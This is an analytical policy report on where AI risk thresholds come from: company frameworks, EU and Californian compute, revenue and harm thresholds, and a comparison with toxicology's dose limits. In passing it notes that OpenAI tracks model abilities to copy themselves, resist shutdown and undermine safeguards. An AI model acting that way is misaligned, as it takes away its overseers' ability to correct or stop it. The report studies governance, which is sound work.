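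Anthropic writes in the same policy that the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are good enough. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed held a similar view.

A company may also have more than one set of thresholds. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit Californian and European requirements. OpenAI (2026) calls the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach, but the two documents cover different risks. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the *Preparedness Framework* in 2025 because it did not fit the definition of severe harm, while the *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for harmful manipulation. Readers therefore need to know which document a threshold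 comes from when OpenAI reports that a model is below it.

### The reasons companies give

Companies explain why they worry about a category of danger much more fully than why they set the threshold at a particular point. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria, for which it credits Meta's framework as a partial source: there is a plausible path to harm, the harm would be severe, existing tools don't already make it possible, it would be immediate or impossible to remedy, and evaluators can measure the capability. The only reason OpenAI gives for where it set "severe" is that it wanted a high bar so that the gravest risks would get attention in proportion to their magnitude. This reason supports a high bar but doesn't explain why OpenAI chose thousands of deaths rather than hundreds or tens of thousands.

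The measurability criterion also affects which dangers get thresholds. OpenAI puts capabilities that don't meet all five criteria on a separate research list, without High or Critical levels. The list includes a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, and to undermine its own safeguards. A danger may therefore lack a threshold because nobody yet knows how to test for it, rather than because the company thinks it is small.

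The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, defends capability thresholds on similar practical grounds. Companies would ideally limit risk itself, but they can test what a model does more reliably than they can estimate how often someone will use it to cause a disaster. This is a good reason to use capabilities as a proxy for risk, but it doesn't help a company decide how much risk to accept. Until the company decides that, it can't tell whether its capability threshold is too high or too low.

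*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where accidents kill people. The criteria cover identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. One of the most widespread weaknesses was risk tolerance, meaning how much risk an organisation is prepared to accept, which companies generally failed to define in numbers. The grades measure what companies have written down, so a careful company with a thin document would score badly, but the written record is what matters for tracing a threshold.

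Anthropic has been unusually frank about why it chose one early threshold. Its first policy, from September 2023, required stronger safeguards for models capable of autonomous replication, which roughly means copying themselves and surviving without human help. In October 2024, Anthropic downgraded the threshold to a "checkpoint" that prompts further testing. It explained that the original had been "motivated by an attempt to establish some threshold" while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought the ability, at the level it had first considered, called for the stronger safeguards. Provisional thresholds are reasonable in a new field, but it would have helped readers if the 2023 policy had labeled this one as provisional.

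The same revision removed the first policy's requirement for a sixfold buffer, measured in the scale of training, between the models Anthropic tested and those that might be dangerous. In a 2024 review that remains on its policy page, the company admitted that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the buffer and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence (Anthropic, 2026). It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. The revised policy requires Anthropic to estimate informally how further training and research would improve its models. This rule is vaguer but better reflects what evaluators could do, though it also makes it harder for outsiders to show that the company has left too small a margin.

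### Baselines and marginal risk

"Significantly help" and "additional harm" have no definite meaning without a baseline, which is the situation without the model. OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before chatbots were in general use. For AI research, OpenAI's baseline is its own researchers' productivity in 2024. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's High cyber threshold refers to "existing" bottlenecks without giving a year, although the company's general criteria mention tools available in 2021.

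Comparing against a fixed year keeps the baseline from drifting, but that year's conditions get harder to recreate over time. Evaluators can't give trial participants the internet as it was in 2021, and people who have used AI for years may no longer work as they would have without it. The internet-only group in the trial by Hong and colleagues is a fair approximation, and evaluators will probably have to settle for something like it.

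The alternative is marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what other available models already pose. Suppose that 10% of novices can complete some dangerous task without AI, and that each company may release any model that raises this by up to 2 percentage points over the best model already available. If every new model uses the whole allowance, the success rate after n releases is

10% + 2n percentage points

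Suppose the baseline level is 10% and each new model may exceed the current baseline by 2 points. If every model uses the full allowance, the level reaches 30% after ten releases, and every release passes. If companies had applied the same allowance to the original 10%, only the first model would have passed. The acceptable level rises because each company's release becomes part of the next company's baseline.

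Still, a good argument for marginal comparisons is that withholding a model protects hardly anyone if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, and it denies everyone else the model's benefits. Marginal risk is the right measure of what a single release will change, but it isn't enough to judge whether the total risk is tolerable. A report that clears a model on marginal grounds should therefore give both the marginal and the total risk.

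OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protections. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that relaxing would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk". It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. The last condition is sensible because it would prevent two companies that both followed it from taking turns weakening their safeguards below each other's. Only the more protective company could relax its safeguards, and it would have to remain more protective. But one reckless developer that didn't follow the condition could still lead the others to weaken their safeguards towards its own level.

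Anthropic uses procedural rules to restrain its reliance on marginal risk. When marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the risk report, not just be informed afterwards. If Anthropic judges the industry's total risk to be high and relies partly on a marginal argument, it must also compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total. These rules make the shift in baseline visible but don't limit how far the total may rise.

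### Anthropic's missing cyber threshold

Some changes to thresholds are easy to miss because the new policy contains no text about what was removed. In version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, Anthropic listed cyber operations as a capability it would investigate further, and put off setting a threshold or matching safeguards. Versions 3.0, from February 2026, and 3.4 have no cyber category. The four thresholds in the current table concern known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

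The changelog does not record the omission. Its entry for version 3.0 describes a "comprehensive rewrite" and refers readers to a separate announcement, and later entries do not mention cyber. Only a reader who compares the versions would find out that Anthropic had once planned to consider a cyber threshold. Anthropic says the policy leaves out some risks the company considers important, so the omission does not show that it ignores hacking. But a high score on a hacking test can trigger a commitment under OpenAI's framework, while Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold.

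### The 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0 also changed what Anthropic commits to do at a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the original policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. The rewritten table separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

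Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. The total risk depends on every developer, so if one careful company paused while others kept developing, the least careful would set the pace of development and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this has not yet happened, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic has kept part of its old promise, but with conditions. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match that model, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, it will delay until its own protections match theirs. The most likely situation may be that several companies are close together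 and at least one of them is careless, which meets neither condition. Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause in that case.

Anthropic has also stopped naming the decisive tests beforehand. It writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is under control. This change began in 2024, when the company stopped relying on prespecified evaluations. It said that fixed tests might miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

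Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving a personal view, defended the rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Karnofsky expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Karnofsky acknowledged that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself more tightly than it was.

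The defence describes the old text accurately, but it also supports the critics' main complaint that a promise the company can rewrite is weak protection when keeping it would hurt the business. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which promised to hold back overly risky models and made no exception for what competitors were doing.

The objection to open-ended evaluation is narrower and, judging by the abandoned sixfold buffer, only partly right. Anthropic tried fixed testing rules, but some of them required measurements that its evaluators could not make. A company can still change its tests from one model to the next and write down, before each round, which results would lead it to declare a threshold crossed. OpenAI does something like this with its "indicative thresholds", which are scores chosen in advance that suggest a model may have reached High or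 Critical, although its advisers also weigh other evidence. If a company has neither a fixed test nor a score chosen beforehand, outsiders have to take its word that the result did not influence its choice of threshold.

OpenAI also decided to revise its framework when it already had a particular model to consider. In the 2025 framework, it expected to update the text before any of its models reached a Critical level. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, disclosed that OpenAI had determined on 7 August that Astra might already have reached that level in cybersecurity, and that it would revise the framework.

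## Where the thresholds in AI law come from

A company can't change a threshold set by statute when its newest model gets close to it. The number is still a policy choice, though, and lawmakers have often explained why they wanted a threshold but not why they set it where they did.

| Threshold | Where it appears | What follows above it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 training operations | EU AI Act | Regulators presume "systemic risk", which the developer must assess and reduce | European Commission |
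| 10^23 training operations | Commission guidelines | The model normally counts as general-purpose, which brings documentation and copyright duties | European Commission |
| One third of the original training compute | Commission guidelines | Whoever modified the model normally becomes responsible for it as a provider | European Commission |
| 10^26 training operations | California's SB 53 | The developer must publish basic facts about its models and report serious incidents | California's legislature |
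| $500 million in annual revenue | California's SB 53 | A developer past 10^26 must also publish and follow a safety framework | California's legislature |
| More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | California's SB 53 | The harm counts as catastrophic | California's legislature |

### The EU's 10^25

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, chiefly models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. Regulators may not learn what a model can do until people are using it, so under the Act they presume that it has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

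EU lawmakers gave their reasons for the threshold in *Recital 111*, one of the numbered explanations that precede the Act's articles. They called training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and asked for an initial threshold that regulators would adjust as algorithms and hardware improved. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from early 2025, adds that the 10^25 threshold is meant to identify the most advanced models, and that training a model at this scale cost tens of millions of euros.

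These are good reasons for a threshold near the scale of the largest models of the time, but they would support 5 × 10^24 or 3 × 10^25 about as well as 10^25. Neither document links 10^25 to an amount of harm or records how the negotiators chose it.

Crossing the threshold puts the burden of proof on the company. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training compute has crossed or will cross 10^25 floating-point operations, which can be before training starts. It may argue at the same time that its model is an exception. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the company should support that argument with actual or forecast benchmark results, and ideally details such as the model's size and training data. It can't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission considers that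 a dangerous model with good protections still poses the risk. The extra duties apply while the Commission decides.

The legal test compares a model with "the most advanced models", which keep improving. A model that would have counted as one of them in 2024 might not in late 2026, and its developer could use this to rebut the presumption even though the model is as capable as before. A baseline that rises with each release creates the same problem. The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as a systemic risk, on grounds such as its number of users, its autonomy or the tools it can use.

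### The Commission's 10^23 and one third

The Act defines a general-purpose model in words, but the Commission wanted a test that small developers could apply easily. It started from a recital about models with at least a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and estimated how much compute developers typically use to train one. The guidelines list eight unnamed models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters. Their estimated training compute ranges from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 operations, and seven of the eight are at or above 10^23.

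Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the consultation draft had proposed 10^22. In a footnote, the Commission explains that it raised the number because several of its original examples were research models from academic groups or non-profits, which it judged unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. Few AI thresholds are documented this well. Readers can see the data, find the judgement that changed the number, and disagree with it. The Commission's guidelines also allow exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose, however much compute its training took.

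The one-third rule applies to a company that modifies someone else's model. The Commission uses a fraction instead of a fixed amount because training on the same extra data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed amount would treat small and large models unequally. That is sensible, but the Commission's only reason for choosing a third is that it expects a modification of that size to change the model significantly. It offers no data to show that a quarter or a half would be worse. It also concedes that few modifications currently reach a third and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking".

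The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so most companies will probably treat these numbers as law.

### Why a compute figure is partly an estimate

Compute sounds like something a company could read off a meter. In practice it usually has to calculate it. For a standard language model, the guidelines give the approximation

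training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 consists of roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Take an invented model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24

The model's estimated training compute is 10% below the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. But the Commission accepts estimates that the company believes are accurate to within 30%, so the true figure could be from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25.

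The counting rules matter too. Suppose that an existing model of the same size wrote some of the training text. It produced 10 trillion tokens, and the company kept the best 1 trillion as part of the 15 trillion. Writing a token takes only the first two operations per parameter, so this adds

2 × (1 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^13) = 2 × 10^24

The total is now 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. The Commission counts the compute used to generate the discarded text because the company needed all of the text to select the best tenth. However, it does not require companies to count the compute behind publicly accessible synthetic text. If the company had published all 10 trillion tokens, its total would be back at 9 × 10^24, with no change to the model or its abilities.

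Other exclusions could be larger. Developers often use distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one, and they need not count the compute used to train the larger model. They can also leave out failed experiments and safety testing. Most of these measurement conventions are defensible, but a company that reports "below 10^25" should say which it used. The Commission asks for something similar from companies that notify it. They must give a figure to two significant digits, with the method and any approximations.

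A company can instead multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved (utilisation). Utilisation is often a guess. One of the eight examples the Commission used to justify its threshold is an image generator trained for 200,000 chip-hours. The Commission assumed 50% utilisation, which gives 1.08 × 10^23 operations. At 40%, the total would be 8.6 × 10^22, which is below the threshold.

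### 10^26 in the United States

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if they trained mainly on biological sequence data. These figures were to apply until the Commerce Department defined its own conditions, and the order gave no reasons for them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* names Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, among those who recommended 10^26, but this does not show why they favoured it.

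California legislators reused the figure in SB 1047, alongside a requirement that the model's training had cost over $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. They used the figure again in SB 53, which defines a frontier model with the order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations".

An early version of SB 53 contained a justification for its threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing in July, reproduces a finding that 10^26 "captures the current frontier" and covers only developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars. Judging by how the later paragraphs were relettered, the committee's amendments deleted this finding. People could have checked its claim about who would be covered every year. Without it, the law has no stated test of whether the threshold is still right.

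The same analysis describes 10^26 as a number of operations per second, although the bill refers to the total used in training. A computer that fast could finish a 10^26-operation training run in one second. A report that cites a compute threshold should therefore give it as a total number of operations.

### California's revenue and harm thresholds

The revenue threshold is easier to trace. In July 2025 the bill's author agreed to cover only developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue, to avoid burdening start-ups. The committee credited the figure to a transparency proposal Anthropic had published that month. By September the threshold had risen to $500 million. In a second analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the increase among several changes made "to address opposition concerns", which also included dropping independent audits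 and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The first figure came from a company that the law would regulate, and the second came from political bargaining. Legislatures routinely decide who should bear the cost of a law, so neither origin makes the threshold illegitimate. But revenue is a poor indicator of danger. A start-up with a dangerous model and few customers has only the lighter duties, and a risk report shouldn't treat its exemption from the heavier ones as evidence of safety.

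The record shows that the harm threshold changed, but not why. The bill that reached the committee in July defined a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or over $1 billion in damage. The committee's amendments lowered 100 to 50 and left the $1 billion unchanged. If legislators considered the two criteria equally grave, the amendment doubled the value they placed on each casualty, from $10 million to $20 million. The analysis does not discuss this, and its commentary still defends the old figure of 100 as a high threshold that captures only the most dire situations.

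The wording around the numbers also changed. In July the harm could come from a single "incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but by September it had to come from a single incident. A long series of AI-assisted thefts that cost $2 billion in total might have qualified under the first wording but probably wouldn't under the second. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the definition gives no probability for this, and companies have to decide what the phrase means.

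SB 53 is clearer about its baseline. It excludes risks from information only if the public can already get that information in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, a broad class that includes frontier models. A company therefore can't exclude a risk by showing that a competitor's model provides the same information.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's threshold for catastrophe is far lower, so a danger could be catastrophic under California law and still too small to count as severe under OpenAI's framework. When a company reports that a model poses no such risk, readers need to know which definition it is using to understand the claim.

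New York amended its law to use the same numbers as California. Its original RAISE Act applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models, according to JD Supra, and had a separate $5 million threshold for distilled models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, as Cooley reports. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a clash between industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. The March 2026 amendment replaced the compute-spending test with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amended Act also uses the threshold of 10^26 operations and the 50-person definition of catastrophe, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's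 *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

New York's legislators chose 10^26 to align their law with California's. The matching thresholds make compliance easier for companies that operate in both states, but New York's choice is not independent evidence that 10^26 is the right threshold.

### Thresholds that companies must write themselves

These numbers mainly determine who has legal duties. The law largely leaves companies to set the more important thresholds, those for how dangerous a model may be.

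In the EU, the Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. They can follow the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and published in July 2025, or show that they comply in some other way. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter must write down its risk acceptance criteria, meaning how it will decide whether a risk is tolerable. It has to do roughly the following:

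1. Define measurable tiers for each main risk, based on what a model can do. The Code names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
2. Include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.
3. Explain how the tiers determine whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, and justify this.
4. Allow a safety margin for weak tests and for changes after the assessment.
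5. Hold back, restrict or withdraw the model if the risk is not acceptable.

The Code covers most of what a good threshold needs, but it does not set the level. One company could set its highest acceptable cyber tier at the ability to take over small, undefended networks and another at the ability to take over well-defended ones, each with a justification. The Commission's AI Office would have to decide whether both were adequate. It has had leverage over developers since 2 August 2026, when the Commission became able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

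California requires less justification. A large developer must follow its published framework, including the thresholds in it. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days after the change. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, which improves on the Seoul commitments. But compliance depends on whether a company respects the threshold it set for itself, so a company with a very lenient threshold can comply while one with a strict threshold fails to. The law therefore gives companies some reason to word cautious promises vaguely. In July the committee argued that outside experts could test models against the published thresholds and verify the companies' reports. This checking works for a threshold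 such as "completes this attack in half of runs", but much less well for one such as "significantly helps".

Legislators also dropped a provision in the July amendments that would have required a report to the Attorney General the first time a model crossed one of its developer's own thresholds. The September definition of a reportable incident does not include such crossings. Companies must still summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state confidential summaries about internal use.

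### The case for and against compute thresholds

Compute has practical advantages over capability tests. A company plans its computing budget before training, so it can know in advance that a model will cross a threshold. The calculation costs almost nothing compared with a laboratory trial, and a regulator can check it against records of chips and running time. Small developers also don't have to run elaborate tests to find out whether a law applies to them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at Newsom's request after the veto, endorses compute only as a first filter to "cheaply screen for entities that may warrant greater scrutiny".

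The main objection to compute thresholds is that compute is a weak proxy for danger. Newsom raised it when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones, or more so, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. In a partial example from Carnegie Endowment (2025), DeepSeek's models were below the 10^26 threshold in October 2025, though US government testers had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable American models. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* notes that some observers also fear companies will stay just under the threshold.

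Newsom nevertheless signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold. This is less inconsistent than it looks, because SB 1047 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, whereas SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. A crude threshold does less damage when the developers it wrongly covers only have to do some paperwork, but it can still do harm by missing a dangerous model.

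Compute thresholds also become outdated as algorithms improve. Reason Foundation cites a rule of thumb that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months. If that held from October 2023 to December 2026, a capability that took 10^26 operations at the start would take about 2 × 10^25, a fifth as many, at the end. A developer could then build the kind of model the executive order was meant to cover without having to report it.

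Whether to raise or lower a threshold over time depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to catch models above a fixed level of danger should fall as training becomes more efficient, while one meant to single out the most advanced models, as in the EU, should rise as the largest training runs grow. Industry lobbyists used the second argument in 2025 to ask the Commission to raise its threshold to 10^26, saying that 10^25 was catching less capable models than lawmakers had intended. People with different aims could accept the same measurements of efficiency and still want to move the threshold in opposite directions.

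The European Commission has not changed the threshold, which is still 10^25 in the consolidated text on its *Article 51* page, dated 27 July 2026. That text incorporates a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The Commission can change the number, or add benchmarks to it, through a delegated act, without lawmakers having to reopen the whole statute.

California chose a slower procedure for changing its thresholds. The July version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General redefine the covered developers by regulation, but the final law only has the state's Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature each year. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027 and may include replacing compute or revenue with criteria based on capabilities. In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* still listed which companies to cover as an open design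 question for California. New York's law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that a new state office will have the power to make rules under it. If California's legislature changes its thresholds in 2027, New York will have to decide whether to copy them again.

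## How toxicology gets from a dose experiment to a legal limit

Toxicologists have been using experiments to set limits since the 1950s, and they document far more of the steps than AI companies or legislators do. Some of their numbers are no better justified than the AI threshold of 10^26 operations, but a reader of a good toxicology file can usually identify those numbers, change them and recalculate the limit.

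### One chemical, from rats to a daily intake

Suppose a laboratory tests a chemical on three groups of 50 rats for two years and then examines their livers. It finds damage in none of the rats that were fed no chemical, in 8 of those fed 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, and in 18 of those fed 30.

Regulators traditionally looked for the highest dose with no statistically significant effect. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains in its *Benchmark Dose Technical Guidance* (2012) that a small experiment can miss a real effect, so poor data tend to produce a lenient limit. With only 10 rats per group, the laboratory might have found liver damage in 2 of 10 at the lower dose, 10 mg/kg. That isn't significantly more than none, so 10 mg/kg would have been classed as a dose with no observed effect. Even finding no damaged livers in a group of 10 is compatible with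 a true damage rate of 31%, just as ten failed attacks on an AI model are compatible with a true success rate of 31%. In simulations and reanalyses of real experiments, doses classed as having no observed effect harmed about 5% to 20% of animals on average.

EPA now prefers the benchmark dose, which is the dose that produces an effect of a chosen size. Here the regulator might choose an extra risk of 10%, meaning damage in a tenth of the rats that would otherwise have stayed healthy. A statistician then fits a curve to the counts. One of the simplest is

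P(d) = 1 − e^(−bd)

where P is the share of rats with damage at a daily dose d, and b is how fast the damage rises with dose. The best fit to the invented counts is b = 0.0156, and P then reaches 10% at a dose of 6.8 mg/kg. This is the benchmark dose. Since 150 rats can't determine b exactly, the statistician also finds the highest value that fits the counts reasonably well. At a one-sided 95% confidence level it is 0.0212, which gives a dose of 5.0 mg/kg.

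The regulator starts from this lower bound. A larger experiment would usually bring the bound closer to 6.8 and so raise the limit, which gives a manufacturer a reason to pay for better data. The regulator then divides by two uncertainty factors, one because people may be more sensitive than rats and one because some people are more sensitive than others:

5 ÷ 10 ÷ 10 = 0.05 mg/kg a day

The result is the reference dose, a daily intake that EPA describes as "likely to be without an appreciable risk" of harm. For a 70 kg person, this is 3.5 mg a day.

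| Number | Value | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Rats with liver damage | 0, 8 and 18 of 50 | Measured |
| Size of effect to look for | 10% extra risk | Chosen |
| Confidence level | 95%, one-sided | Conventional |
| Benchmark dose | 6.8 mg/kg a day | Measured, given the 10% and the curve |
| Lower bound | 5 mg/kg a day | Measured, given the 10%, the curve and the 95% |
| Allowance for differences between rats and people | 10 | Conventional |
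| Allowance for differences among people | 10 | Conventional |
| Reference dose | 0.05 mg/kg a day | A mixture of all three |

If the regulator chose 5% instead of 10%, the lower bound would fall to 2.4 mg/kg and the reference dose to 0.024, from the same data. EPA asks scientists always to report the benchmark dose at 10%, because most cancer experiments can't reliably detect much smaller effects and a common level makes chemicals comparable. But it adds that 10% is "not a default" for setting limits, and that whoever picks a level should justify it. A toxicology file can therefore contain one benchmark dose for comparing chemicals and another for setting the limit.

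### The factors of ten

The two factors of 10 go back to a single factor of 100. In 1954 Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, toxicologists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), proposed dividing a dose that did animals no harm by 100 to get an acceptable daily intake for people. According to the encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors*, scientists now often explain the 100 as 10 for differences between species times 10 for differences among people. As quoted in *the origin of the 10⁻⁶ "one in a million" acceptable cancer risk*, Lehman and Fitzhugh called the factor of 100 "a good target but not an absolute yardstick". They saw no scientific or mathematical way to arrive at an absolute value.

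Regulators later added more factors. *The RfD and the uncertainty-factor tower* lists a factor of 10 for estimating lifetime effects from a short study, another for an experiment in which every dose did harm, and another for missing studies. Regulators multiply all the factors together, so a chemical with one of these gaps gets a total factor of 1,000, and one with two gaps gets 10,000.

A factor of 10 for human variation is partly an estimate of how much people differ and partly a safety margin in case they differ more, and the file rarely separates the two. The factors are conventions that evidence can replace. FEMA, the US emergency management agency, describes values such as 10 and 3 as defaults for when there are no data on the particular chemical.

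### One in a million

EPA has traditionally treated cancer differently, on the assumption that even a tiny dose carries some risk. It draws a straight line from the lower bound to zero dose, unless evidence about how the chemical causes cancer supports another approach. Suppose the rats had developed tumours instead of liver damage. Leaving aside adjustments for body size, a risk of 10% at 5 mg/kg is 2% per mg/kg, so the reference dose of 0.05 mg/kg would carry a risk of 1 in 1,000. To reduce the risk to one in a million, the regulator would have to set the limit at 0.00005 mg/kg, a thousand times lower.

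No affordable experiment could test the straight-line assumption, since detecting a risk of one in a million would take millions of rats. Other curves may fit the same data but give very different risks at low doses. For one level of exposure to the sweetener saccharin, estimates ranged from one death per billion people to 1,200 cancers per million, according to Wagner (1995), in *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation*.

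The target of one in a million is a poorly documented choice. *The Myth of 10⁻⁶ as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (Kelly, 1991) reports that none of the agencies Kelly asked could produce a record of where the figure came from. Kelly traced it to a cancer scare over cranberries in 1959, after which officials wanted to know how much of a carcinogen was safe. Mantel and Bryan (1961) offered a method and defined "virtual safety" as a risk of one in 100 million, without deriving the number. Mantel later told Kelly, "We just pulled it out of a hat." The FDA adopted the figure in a 1973 proposal on drug residues in meat, then relaxed it a hundredfold to one in a million in the final rule of 1977.

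A threshold chosen arbitrarily can still be right. Decades later, Finkel and Johnson asked members of the public which risks they considered negligible. *Finkel Johnson and empirical elicitations of risk magnitudes* (2024), a commentary on their work, concludes that the answers support one in a million. If so, the threshold now has a justification that it lacked in 1977, though the answers may partly reflect the standard people had lived with for decades.

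### Assessment and management

In its 1983 report, the US National Research Council asked agencies to distinguish risk assessment, which estimates the danger, from risk management, which decides what to do about it. Assessment has four steps: identify the hazard, relate dose to response, estimate how much people are exposed to, and characterise the resulting risk. The rat experiment is part of assessment, and a decision to restrict the chemical is part of management.

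The committee thought that assessment involved policy too. Wagner credits it with identifying dozens of questions within assessment that scientists could not settle by experiment, such as whether to count benign tumours along with malignant ones. The committee wanted agencies to write down the basis for each such choice. The factors of 10 in the invented example are choices of this kind, although they look like science because they come in the middle of a calculation.

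Two later reports from the Council qualified the separation. *Understanding Risk* (1996) warned that experts working alone may produce a sound answer to the wrong question. It proposed that officials and the people affected help frame the analysis and discuss it as it proceeds. *Science and Decisions* (2009) kept the separation but recommended that managers set out their options before the assessment began, so that scientists could study the differences between them that mattered to the decision. Neither report allowed managers to dictate the findings. For an AI company, this means the people who set thresholds should help decide what to test but have no say in the scoring.

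### PFOA in drinking water

PFOA is a long-lasting industrial chemical that manufacturers used to make non-stick coatings. US law gives it two limits in drinking water. One is the health goal, a level at which EPA expects no harm, with a margin of safety. EPA set PFOA's goal at zero because of its long-standing policy of doing so for probable carcinogens. That policy assumes that every dose carries some risk, although no experiment has shown that a single molecule is dangerous.

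Water companies can't achieve the health goal of zero, and laboratories couldn't confirm it if they did. The law therefore requires EPA to set the enforceable limit as close to the goal as is feasible, taking cost into account. In 2024 EPA chose 4 parts per trillion, about the lowest concentration that laboratories could measure reliably. This limit doesn't mark the point where danger begins, since water with 3.9 parts per trillion still exceeds the health goal and water with 4.1 is hardly more dangerous.

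On 20 May, EPA (2026) proposed extending the compliance deadline from April 2029 to April 2031 for water systems that request it. EPA stressed that the limit would stay at 4. The agency has little freedom to loosen the limit because the drinking water law requires any revision to be at least as protective, as Teodoro (2026) points out. The limit also faced challenges in a federal appeals court, according to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA's PFAS Drinking Water Regulation*. Mondaq (2026) reported that EPA intended to finalize the extension before the end of the year.

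The proposal also contains a third number, 12 parts per trillion. PolicyRisk's *EPA Gives Water Systems Extra Time on PFAS Limits* explains that EPA would treat the two-year delay as posing no "unreasonable risk to health" below that concentration. Systems at or above it would need interim protection, such as filters at the tap. A town with 10 parts per trillion would therefore be above the health goal and the enforceable limit but below the level at which EPA would require action during the delay. Describing its water as "within the limit" would be unclear without naming the limit.

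### Bisphenol A: two agencies, a thousandfold gap

Bisphenol A is used in some plastics and in the linings of food cans. In April 2023 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) cut the tolerable daily intake for the chemical to 0.2 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, 20,000 times below its previous value. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) did its own analysis and arrived at 200 nanograms, 1,000 times EFSA's value, as BeverageDaily's *‘Bisphenol A in food is a health risk’* (2023) reported.

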